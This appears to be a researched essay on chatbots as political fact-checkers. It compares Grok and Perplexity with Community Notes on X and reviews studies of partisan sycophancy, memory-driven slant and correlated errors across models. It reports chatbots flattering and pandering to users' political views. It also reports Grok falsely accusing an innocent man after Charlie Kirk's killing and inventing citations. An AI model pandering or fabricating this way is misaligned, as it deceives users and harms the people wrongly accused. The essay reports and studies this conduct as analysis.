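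### Asking a chatbot in public

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests on X between February and September 2025. Users sent them to Grok and to Perplexity, another company's chatbot with an account on the platform. Most of the requests concerned politics, economics and current events. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues describe how people also ask Grok to settle arguments in progress, a role they call "truth arbiter". In this role, Grok comes close to being an intermediary between the two sides.

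The two sides tended to ask different bots, however. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. When both bots rated the same post, their ratings matched 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false, so a Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity would have gotten opposite answers.

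Renault and colleagues also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's service for developers did better than the public bot, and about as well as a second fact-checker. So some of the public bot's shortfall came from how X had set it up rather than from the model's abilities.

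The gap may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a revised version of the study from September 2026, with 1.56 million requests and 188 rated posts. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. On a typical questioned post, Grok may therefore disagree with a professional about as often as another professional would. But an agreement rate counts all disagreements equally, whether the bot calls a half-true claim true or says a dead man is alive.

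In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, but this did not happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent* (2026) reports that a chatbot's perceived political leaning made no difference to how much it lowered trust in false headlines, so perhaps people reacted to something particular about Grok, such as its connection with Elon Musk. In the same experiment, chatbots also changed people's trust in news when their answers were wrong or inconclusive, which makes mistakes like those below more serious.

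### The first day after Charlie Kirk's killing

A day after a gunman shot Kirk at a university in Utah, Perplexity's account on X stated that Kirk had never been shot and was "still alive". When X users asked Grok about an authentic video of the shooting, it answered that the video was a "meme edit" made for comic effect and that Kirk was "fine and active as ever".

Grok then helped to accuse the wrong man. It stated that news organizations had identified the shooter as Michael Mallinson, a registered Democrat from Utah, and cited CNN and the *New York Times*, but neither had reported this. Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto, and thousands of posts named him as the killer. Grok's false claim that the killer was a Democrat came while the real gunman was still at large and many right-wing influencers were calling for retribution against the left, according to *False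 AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, an AFP report in The Star.

NewsGuard had just tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims about the news almost twice as often as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to chatbots answering questions they would once have declined, and warned that their web searches also pick up falsehoods. In the first hours after a shooting, the best answer to "who did it?" is often that nobody knows yet, but a bot built to answer everything may not say so.

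Community Notes would have had a better chance of stopping the claim about Mallinson. Democratic raters had an obvious reason to check it, and their objections could have blocked a note that repeated it. But Community Notes is much less useful for correcting what Grok has already posted, because Grok answers in replies, which rarely get notes. In Wack and Warren's data, only one of 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check had a visible note.

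### One bot, several answers

A single bot can give different people different answers, just as bots from different makers, such as Perplexity and Grok, can. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, found this with Grok during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies.

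Those answers contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* reports that 31% of the early answers confirmed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others denied it. Some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok misreported the video's only text, "Tel Aviv", as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport". Even without personalization, two people could ask nearly the same question about the same video and leave with opposite beliefs.

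Then a Community Note appeared on the post. Grok began citing it within about a minute and went on to do so 67 times. Its answers became more accurate, though a few still treated the footage as real. Grok also consistently replied that it could not verify a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent.

Newer models still make such mistakes. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, Grok sometimes missed manipulated images and sometimes gave correct answers that cited professional fact-checkers. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began questioning Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing its own checks, and found multiple errors.

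### What the wait buys

Grok's main advantage is speed, though people are often slow to ask it. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with the bot from the spring of 2025. Half of the requests to verify a post came more than six hours after the post went up. Grok typically replied to a request in less than three minutes. The first visible Community Note, if there was one, typically appeared 21 hours after the post. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) estimates that about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened before the note appears.

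Wack and Warren compared the two systems on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026.

| | Grok | Community Notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned posts with an answer or a visible note | 83% | 3.3% | Wack and Warren |
| Typical wait after a user's question | 59 seconds | 7.3 hours | Wack and Warren |
| Gives a link or names a source | 30% of answers | 88% of human notes, all AI notes | Wack and Warren; R Street Institute |
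| Can publicly confirm that a post is true | Yes | No | Wack and Warren |
| Typical audience | 44 views | Anyone who sees the post after the note appears | Bobek and colleagues |

The last two rows matter for common ground because people can be wrong by rejecting true claims as well as by accepting false ones, and partisans may be quick to doubt accurate posts from the other side. Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51% true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in this sample, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear. These figures rely on Grok's verdicts, although Perplexity agreed with about four in five of those it could check.

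Hardly anyone sees Grok's answers. A bot that privately corrects one reader may improve that person's beliefs, but it doesn't show the same correction to their opponents. A note under a post is visible to both the post's supporters and its critics.

X has since changed both systems. Grok now answers only paying subscribers at busy times, which may well include the hours after a shocking event. In July 2026 Musk said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). If the messages go to people who saw the post before the note appeared, they could undo some of the harm caused by the delay. X also lets human writers refine notes that bots have proposed, according to Indicator.

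The accuracy that human raters add is harder to estimate. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. That figure isn't directly comparable to Grok's 54.5% agreement with fact-checkers, because the notes covered one well-researched subject, while users asked Grok about whatever they had come across. The 98% also measures whether notes were accurate, rather than whether two people gave a post the same rating.

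AI notes differ from Grok's replies in more than having human raters. The Community Writer can decline to write a note, and its filters discard most of its drafts before any volunteer sees them. Its newer models also had special training for the task. Even without human raters, a cautious AI might avoid many of Grok's mistakes, including the one about Mallinson.

A better test would have fact-checkers judge notes drafted by the same AI, including those that raters approved, rejected and left undecided. If the undecided notes were almost as accurate as the approved ones, requiring human approval would mostly reduce the number of posts that get notes. If they were much less accurate, the delay would be justified. None of these studies made that comparison.

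Grok and Community Notes also affect each other. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimate that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok arrived than earlier trends would have predicted. This suggests that Grok reduced participation but doesn't prove it, because something else may have changed at the same time. AI writers have since helped raise the daily number of visible notes by 86%, according to Miller and colleagues, but they can't replace the people who rate notes. If users get their answers from Grok and stop rating notes, there will be less of the approval that Community Notes depends on.

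The two now also form a loop. Questions to Grok help determine which posts the Community Writer considers, a version of Grok drafts the note, and Grok may later cite that note as evidence. If the draft contains a mistake that raters miss, Grok could repeat it to a reader who asks whether the note is correct.

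## Do opposed groups get the same answers, and do they trust the same AI?

An AI can give opposed groups the same facts only if both groups use it and it answers both in the same way. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the March 2026 *Financial Times* article that likens AI to radio and television, also tested how the leading chatbots influence their users' views. Its author, John Burn-Murdoch, reports that all of them nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert views. Grok led conversations towards the centre-right, which pushed most people to the right but pulled hardline conservatives back to the centre. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek led conversations about as far towards the centre-left. Burn-Murdoch writes that this held even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics, and after he allowed for sycophancy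 and for differences in which chatbots each party's supporters use.

### What the *Financial Times* analysis can't show

This analysis simulated changes of opinion rather than measuring them in real people. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that LLMs played the users. Burn-Murdoch gave half of these simulated users opinions based on survey data (from the Cooperative Election Study of American voters, according to Language Log) and had all of the users discuss politics with each chatbot. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's answer.

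That amounts to assuming a reliance of 0.2 for everyone. The gap between two opposed users then becomes:

new gap = 0.8 × old gap + 0.2 × gap between the answers they get

The gap between users can grow only if the chatbots' answers are further apart than the users' opinions already were, so the calculation was very likely to show convergence. The more informative result is that the chatbots' answers were less extreme than the opinions of the most partisan users. This doesn't show how far real people would follow those answers. Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% comes from a study of LLMs instructed to persuade, which is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

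Moderate users could even drift apart if each party has its own chatbot, although both chatbots are moderate. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), ChatGPT's answers are at 40 and Grok's are at 60, and each user moves a fifth of the way toward their chatbot's position. A Democrat at 20 who uses ChatGPT moves to 24, and a Republican at 80 who uses Grok moves to 76, so they get closer. But a Democrat at 45 moves to 44 and a Republican at 55 moves to 56, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 12.

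Comparing answers with public opinion also can't show that the answers are right. Most questions about policy preferences have no objectively correct answer, so they can't support Burn-Murdoch's claim, quoted in the blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), that LLMs tend towards "objective reality". His evidence on conspiracy theories supports it better, because the chatbots almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, and those claims are false whatever the public thinks. The blog post also argues that the survey questions exaggerate the difference between the parties, and that the far-left end of the scale is roughly where Barack Obama stands. If so, a nudge away from the "extreme" left could move people away from an ordinary Democratic position.

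Another test with simulated users had much more discouraging results. For *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had LLMs with political personas talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Although the personas never stated their ideology, the chatbots adjusted to it, recommending different news sources and expressing different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view, especially when the persona was extreme.

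The two findings can both be true, because a chatbot can pander to a user and still be more moderate than that user. Suppose opinions are scored from 0 to 100, and a chatbot answers 50 to a user whose views it doesn't know. If it answers 65 to a user at 90, it has moved 15 points toward that user but is still 25 points more moderate. It might answer 35 to a user at 10, so the two users would get different answers.

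### Real accounts before the midterms

ChatGPT can draw on what a user told it months ago, but simulated users have no such history. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, therefore tested real accounts. The project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and ran the audit from October 31 to November 3, just before the midterms.

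A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own ChatGPT account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two LLMs, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the repeats let the researchers subtract this ordinary variation from the difference between answers with memory on and off.

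With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. If the answers to Democrats and Republicans moved equally far in opposite directions, they ended up less than 0.2 points apart. Hardly anyone would notice that difference by reading two answers side by side. The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

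An average can hide larger shifts in individual answers. With memory off, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer (rated 0). With memory on, the answer got the most Democratic rating possible and recommended the Democratic candidate. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasized. Their sources and tone barely changed, so someone who checks the links might not notice it. Memory affected the slant most on questions about the news, where common facts matter most.

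These results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The audit may also understate how much answers differ in practice. Turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous, because ChatGPT can often still see their name and rough location. Everyone also sent the same neutral questions, while in real life a Republican might ask why tariffs are working and a Democrat why they are failing. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections* that an MIT team studying the chatbots' election answers thinks it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias, though the team advises voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

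### When beliefs and wishes conflict

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) argues that committed partisans are not the main problem with AI sycophancy. This departs from the usual worry that a chatbot creates an echo chamber by confirming what those partisans already think. In the paper's model, an AI knows more than the user about some fact that bears on policy. The model distinguishes what the user believes about this fact from what the user would like to believe. The AI aims both to be accurate and to leave the user feeling well off, and the second aim gives it a reason to tilt its answer towards what the user would like to be true.

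A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this affects some people more than others. Suppose American shoppers pay 60% of the cost of a tariff. Two supporters of the tariff would both like the figure to be 40%. One already believes it is 40%. The other is torn, having watched prices rise, and correctly believes it is 60%. Both will move halfway towards whatever the AI tells them. The AI gives each of them an answer halfway between the truth and the answer that would please them most.

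| | Contented supporter | Torn supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Would like to believe | 40% | 40% |
| Believes before asking | 40% | 60% |
| Answer that would leave them believing 40% | 40% | 20% |
| The AI's actual answer | 50% | 40% |
| Believes afterwards | 45% | 50% |

The contented supporter gets a slanted answer but still moves towards the truth, while the torn supporter starts with an accurate belief and ends up with a wrong one. Pleasing someone who believes 60% takes a much lower number, because the answer has to offset their existing belief. A conflict between beliefs and wishes can therefore produce extreme messages. Someone who started at 80% would be told 30%, which is lower than even they would like the figure to be.

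A torn opponent of the tariff would like the figure to be 80% but, like the torn supporter, correctly believes it is 60%. By the same rule, the AI answers 80%, and the opponent ends up at 70%. The two agreed before they asked the same AI, and afterwards they are 20 points apart.

All of these users accept the AI's answers as given. In the paper, sophisticated users expect the tilt and correct for the predictable part. They still learn less than they could from an impartial adviser, because the AI's answers respond less to the facts. In the tariff example, if the true figure rises by 10 points, the answer rises by only 5, which is harder to distinguish from the ordinary variation in a chatbot's answers. People who know more to begin with get more informative and less slanted advice, so those who most need the AI's help get the worst advice.

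Egorov thinks torn people are probably also the most likely to ask an AI. That is plausible, but neither this claim nor the strength of the AI's pandering is based on data. The paper suggests measuring pandering by varying a user's stated beliefs and stated preferences separately and seeing how the answers change. The Princeton audit recorded participants' party and ideology, which mix the two. If most partisans already believe what they would like to believe, the small average slant in the audit could hide much more slanted answers to the people who don't.

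### Does sycophantic advice drive people apart?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how sycophancy affects people's choices. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or how to invest. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

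Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the advice to push people further apart. The extra-sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence, but it did not leave people further apart than having no chat did.

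Conlon and Schwardmann think people converged because the chatbots still supplied useful information and most users allowed for the flattery. People who used AI at least once a week converged more than those who used it less, perhaps because they knew what to expect. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. The market doesn't seem to be making chatbots more sycophantic, at least for now. Participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and 102 other LLMs were, on average, about as sycophantic as the ordinary one.

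This is good evidence against the idea that any amount of flattery must polarize people. It is weaker evidence about Democrats and Republicans, because only a few of the tasks touched on politics, and people change their minds more easily about an investment than about abortion. One of the political tasks was whether to support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation, and few people would defend their opinion on that trade-off as part of who they are.

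Where party loyalties are strong, the effect seems to disappear. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Rathje and others in which conversations with standard models about four highly polarized political issues had no effect on attitudes. Models explicitly told to flatter or challenge users sometimes shifted them. This fits *DeliberationBench*, where the party gap hardly changed. In these experiments, ordinary chatbots have so far neither made partisans more extreme nor brought the parties closer together.

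An AI that argues with its users is also harder to build than one that agrees with them. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 chatbots pose as Democrats and Republicans. They had to give the model longer instructions for disagreeing than for agreeing, because it tended to be too accommodating, especially towards members of its assigned party. Participants in these experiments talked to the chatbot for no more than a few minutes at a time. A system that has learned a user's preferences over a year may flatter more skilfully, and the user may be less alert to the flattery.

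### Chatbots for one side

A chatbot can't give both sides the same facts if only one side uses it, even if it treats all users alike. Some companies now market chatbots to conservatives. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, the Political Compass Test and a Pew quiz, and asked every question three times. Two of the seven came from conservative social media companies: Arya, from Gab, and Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social.

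Arya's answers leaned right, as its makers presumably intended. Pew's quiz placed it in the category furthest to the right, and it rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. It also changed its answer to 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them. Truth Search cited a handful of right-leaning outlets, some of them barely relevant to the question, but both quizzes placed its answers on the left.

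A company can easily change one of its chatbot's answers, but the change evidently doesn't carry over to all the others. In July 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called this answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day's version answered low birth rates. Grok had also moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since earlier testing, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

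According to Brookings, the other mainstream chatbots had not moved right by late 2025 and still leaned left when they answered. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. However, when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it boasted that the model's political tilt was "comparable to Grok", according to The New Republic.

Quizzes make a chatbot choose between fixed options, which is not how people use chatbots, and a single score can mislead. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reviews research showing that most larger models lean slightly left on average, but the same model may take a right-wing line on immigration and a left-wing line on reproductive rights. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 31 LLMs with legislators and describe the models as "usually ideologically inconsistent". They dispute the common finding that the models' political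 biases are small. Strong slants in opposite directions can average out to a moderate score, but people who ask about either issue still get a slanted answer.

How much chatbots appear to differ also depends on which ones a study includes. *Forskare* (Karlgren, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden placed five of six large models in the political middle and one far from it. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) covers an analysis which found that six chatbots, including Arya, handled political questions very differently. A study that adds one openly partisan chatbot will find more disagreement, even if hardly anybody uses that chatbot.

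### Trust and use by party

Much less is known about which AI each party trusts. Surveys that compare the parties tend to measure use rather than trust. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. The gap has persisted, but it is modest and may reflect people's jobs more than their opinions of AI. An accountant whose employer pays for ChatGPT might use it daily without trusting it on politics.

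The research on fact-checking suggests some partisan divide in which AI people use. On X, Republicans favoured Grok and Democrats favoured Perplexity, and party affected how people responded to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. But X users who call a chatbot into a public argument are an unusual group, and they may use something else in private.

A survey could answer much of this question by asking Democrats and Republicans which AI they last used for a political question and how much they believed the answer. Asking about trust in AI in general would not be enough, since a Republican may trust Grok but distrust ChatGPT.

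### Different brands, similar answers

The biggest AI companies' chatbots have so many users that they almost certainly serve many people from both US parties, even if some partisans prefer a rival. Google reports more than a billion monthly users for Gemini, and a Pew survey found that a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily, according to Kotran.

AI products with different brands overlap more than their marketing suggests. Truth Search runs on Perplexity, which is probably why its answers leaned left. A Republican on Truth Social and a Democrat who tags Perplexity on X may therefore be consulting much the same system with a different list of sources. The sources don't divide neatly by party either. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used when asked about the 2026 Senate races. Grok, the favourite of Republicans on X, drew especially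 heavily on the *New York Times*, while Claude relied on Wikipedia.

The answer people get depends heavily on what they tell the AI about themselves. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models from three companies for advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters in Japan's early 2026 general election. Changing a voter's policy views shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details shifted them by at most 7 points. For left-leaning voters, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house, according to *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*.

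Voting advice should depend on what the voter wants, so it can reasonably differ between left and right, but an answer about how a tariff has affected prices should be the same for both. If a left-leaning voter in Japan had doubted the first chatbot's advice and asked a competitor's, the second chatbot would probably have recommended the same party.

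## Why does a shared intermediary make errors line up, and do several models help?

Asking a second chatbot is a useful check only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first. Likewise, agreement between a Democrat and a Republican is much weaker evidence for a claim if both got it from ChatGPT. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly with juries and elections in mind.

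### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. His jury theorem applies to a group voting on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. It assumes that each member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group (using odd numbers to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

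Without independence, the mistakes don't cancel out. If all 101 members copy one person who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) calls independence arguably the theorem's most important assumption in practice, and gives the example of advertising, where one message can move many votes together.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking about it, so their votes aren't independent. If a witness lies convincingly, most jurors will probably get the verdict wrong, and adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. In a more realistic version of the jury theorem, even a very large group is right only about as often as the shared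 evidence points to the right answer. If the evidence misleads people on one question in ten, a majority of millions of voters will still be wrong on about one in ten.

A standard way to model a shared source is to add an "opinion leader", whose judgment each voter copies with probability π and otherwise ignores. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives a limit on π below which a large majority still finds the truth, even when the leader is wrong:

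π < Δ / (Δ + 1)

Here Δ is the margin by which voters would favour the right answer on their own. If 60% would choose the right answer and 40% the wrong one, Δ is 0.2 and the limit is one sixth. At that limit, five sixths of voters still judge for themselves and 60% of them are right, so their correct votes are half of all votes.

Now suppose that the leader is an AI that is right 90% of the time, and that each voter copies it with probability 0.25. Each voter becomes more accurate, with the average rising from 60% to 67.5%. But when the AI is wrong, only 45% of the votes are right, so the majority vote in a large electorate goes from being right almost always to being right 90% of the time.

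Very little copying is enough to make the theorem's guarantee fail. Karge shows that if the leader is only as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π², where π is the probability that a voter copies the leader. With 60% accuracy, the guarantee fails once that correlation reaches about 0.03. Few people would notice a correlation that small by comparing two voters' answers to a series of questions.

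The loss is smaller in practice, because no real electorate starts with independent errors. People already share newspapers, party leaders and schoolbooks. A shared AI replaces some of these influences with one that may be more accurate but reaches both sides.

### Two groups and one AI

Most factual disagreements are about amounts, not yes-or-no answers. In an illustration with invented numbers, two groups estimate a series of quantities, such as the share of ICE arrestees who have a criminal conviction. Each group's errors average zero over many questions, but on any one question it typically misses by about 10 points, so its error variance (the average squared error) is 100. A shared AI typically misses by about 6 points, so its error variance is 36. The errors of the AI and the two groups are all independent of one another.

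Both groups give the AI's answer the same reliance, *w* (the weight that the earlier formula called *r*). Each group's error then becomes:

new error = (1 − *w*) × own error + *w* × the AI's error

Since the two parts are independent, their variances add up:

- Each group's error variance is 100(1 − *w*)² + 36*w*².
- The expected squared belief gap is 200(1 − *w*)². The AI's error is the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other.
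- The correlation between the groups' errors is 36*w*² divided by each group's error variance.
- If someone averages the two estimates, the error variance of the average is 50(1 − *w*)² + 36*w*².

| Reliance (*w*) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's error variance | 100 | 34 | 27 | 36 |
| Expected squared belief gap | 200 | 50 | 8 | 0 |
| Correlation of the groups' errors | 0 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1 |
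| Error variance of the groups' average | 50 | 21.5 | 25 | 36 |

As in the earlier examples, an inaccurate AI shrinks the gap just as much as an accurate one. If the AI's error variance were 400, compared with 100 for each group, a reliance of 0.5 would still shrink the squared gap from 200 to 50, but it would raise each group's error variance from 100 to 125.

When reliance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, both groups become more accurate and the gap between them almost disappears, but their average becomes less accurate. At 0.5, the groups' own errors still partly cancel in the average. At 0.8, most of the remaining error comes from the AI, and averaging doesn't reduce it because both groups share it.

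The best level of reliance therefore depends on which estimate needs to be accurate. A single group's estimate is most accurate at *w* = 100/(100 + 36), or about 0.74. The average of the two groups' estimates is most accurate at 50/(50 + 36), or about 0.58. With ten groups, the average of their independent guesses already has an error variance of 10, so the AI helps less and the best reliance is 10/(10 + 36), or about 0.22.

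Suppose ten groups each rely on the AI as much as makes their own estimate most accurate. Every group's error variance falls from 100 to about 26, but the variance of their average error rises from 10 to about 20. With as few as five groups, the average is less accurate than if nobody had used the AI. No group has made a mistake, since relying on the AI less would make its own estimate less accurate.

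Elections and legislatures combine the judgments of Democrats and Republicans, though more roughly than by averaging their guesses. Where nothing combines them, only each group's own accuracy matters. For example, if each party governs its own state using its own estimates, the higher reliance of 0.74 is right for both.

### What if the groups err in opposite directions?

The illustration assumes that the groups' errors are independent, but partisans often have reasons to err in opposite directions. In the extreme case, whenever Democrats guess 10 points too low, Republicans guess 10 points too high. Each group is as inaccurate as before and the squared gap between them doubles to 400, but their average is exactly right. Any reliance on the AI then makes the average less accurate. The average's error variance rises from 0 to 9 at a reliance of 0.5, and to 23 at 0.8.

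Real errors are unlikely to cancel so neatly. If the correlation between the two groups' errors is −0.5, the average is most accurate at a reliance of about 0.41. If the groups tend to make the same mistake, with a correlation of 0.5, the best reliance rises to about 0.68. So a shared AI improves the combined judgment least when opposite biases divide the groups, which is also when it has the most disagreement to remove. It helps most when the groups already agree on something false, provided the AI doesn't make the same error.

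That condition may not hold, because LLMs learn from what people write. If the AI's errors correlate at 0.5 with each group's, then at a reliance of 0.5 each group's error variance is 49 instead of 34, and the variance of the groups' average error is 36.5 instead of 21.5. The squared gap between the groups still falls to 50.

The illustration also assumes that both groups hear the same answer, rely on it equally, and adopt the AI's mistakes as readily as its correct answers. People who could tell when the AI was wrong would do better than the table suggests. The illustration further assumes that the AI's errors average out to zero. But an AI that always overestimated the cost of immigration would push both groups the same way on every question about it, and asking more questions would not cancel the error.

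### What hiring shows about monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call it "monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unexpected shock, which is the usual worry about monoculture.

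In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under fairly general conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did. Yet the two firms would hire better people in total if both used human evaluators instead.

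The loss comes from the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second must take the runner-up from the same list, which may have ranked an excellent candidate near the bottom. An independent evaluator makes different mistakes and may spot that candidate.

Individual and joint accuracy conflict as they do in the example with ten groups, but here the reason is that two firms can't hire the same person. The hiring result shows that people can have good reasons to adopt a shared system that leaves them worse off together, and that they may not notice, since each can see that the system beats their own judgment. It doesn't show that a society is worse off when both parties consult one accurate source, because both parties can believe the same true fact.

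The size of the loss depends on the case. In one example with three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the people hired were worth about 4% less in total. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got a value of about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. But the loss can be much larger. In some cases the researchers constructed, the people hired would be worth more than their wages under the best arrangement, but less than their wages when both firms use the algorithm. The harm vanishes under one common model of ranking errors, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm sometimes does better by sharing its competitor's ranking. The harm also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, because both firms then get excellent candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related hiring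 market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Total losses can hide what happens to particular people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often every system fails the same individual, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. Its score is the share of people whom all the systems fail, divided by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. If two systems each fail 10% of people, unrelated failures would overlap for 1% of people. If the overlap is actually 5%, the score is 5.

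The researchers suspected that systems built from the same parts would fail the same people. To test this, they trained sets of models to predict things such as whether a person has health insurance. In some sets, the models all learned from the same records, while in others they learned from separate records drawn from the same population. Average accuracy was nearly identical, but models that shared records generally failed the same people more often.

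Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. In tests on a small collection of celebrity photographs, the failures of models built on the same pretrained model overlapped less than those of models trained only on those photographs. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model's broader data kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the small collection. A shared component can therefore reduce shared errors if it adds enough information that the alternatives lack. The overlap was consistently greater for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing average results by group can miss it. Similarly, an audit that compares only chatbots' average accuracy or political slant could miss questions that they all get wrong.

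### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the errors of more than 350 LLMs. It uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic and professional subjects, and a new set of ratings of how well résumés fit job descriptions. One collection comes from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the other from HELM, a Stanford testing project.

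The researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the models picked the same wrong answer. Otherwise, two good models would count as similar just because both are usually right.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

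Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Some overlaps were easy to explain, such as the one between two versions of Meta's Llama, which gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The overlap between a Google model and one from the company Writer was harder to explain. Both failed about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

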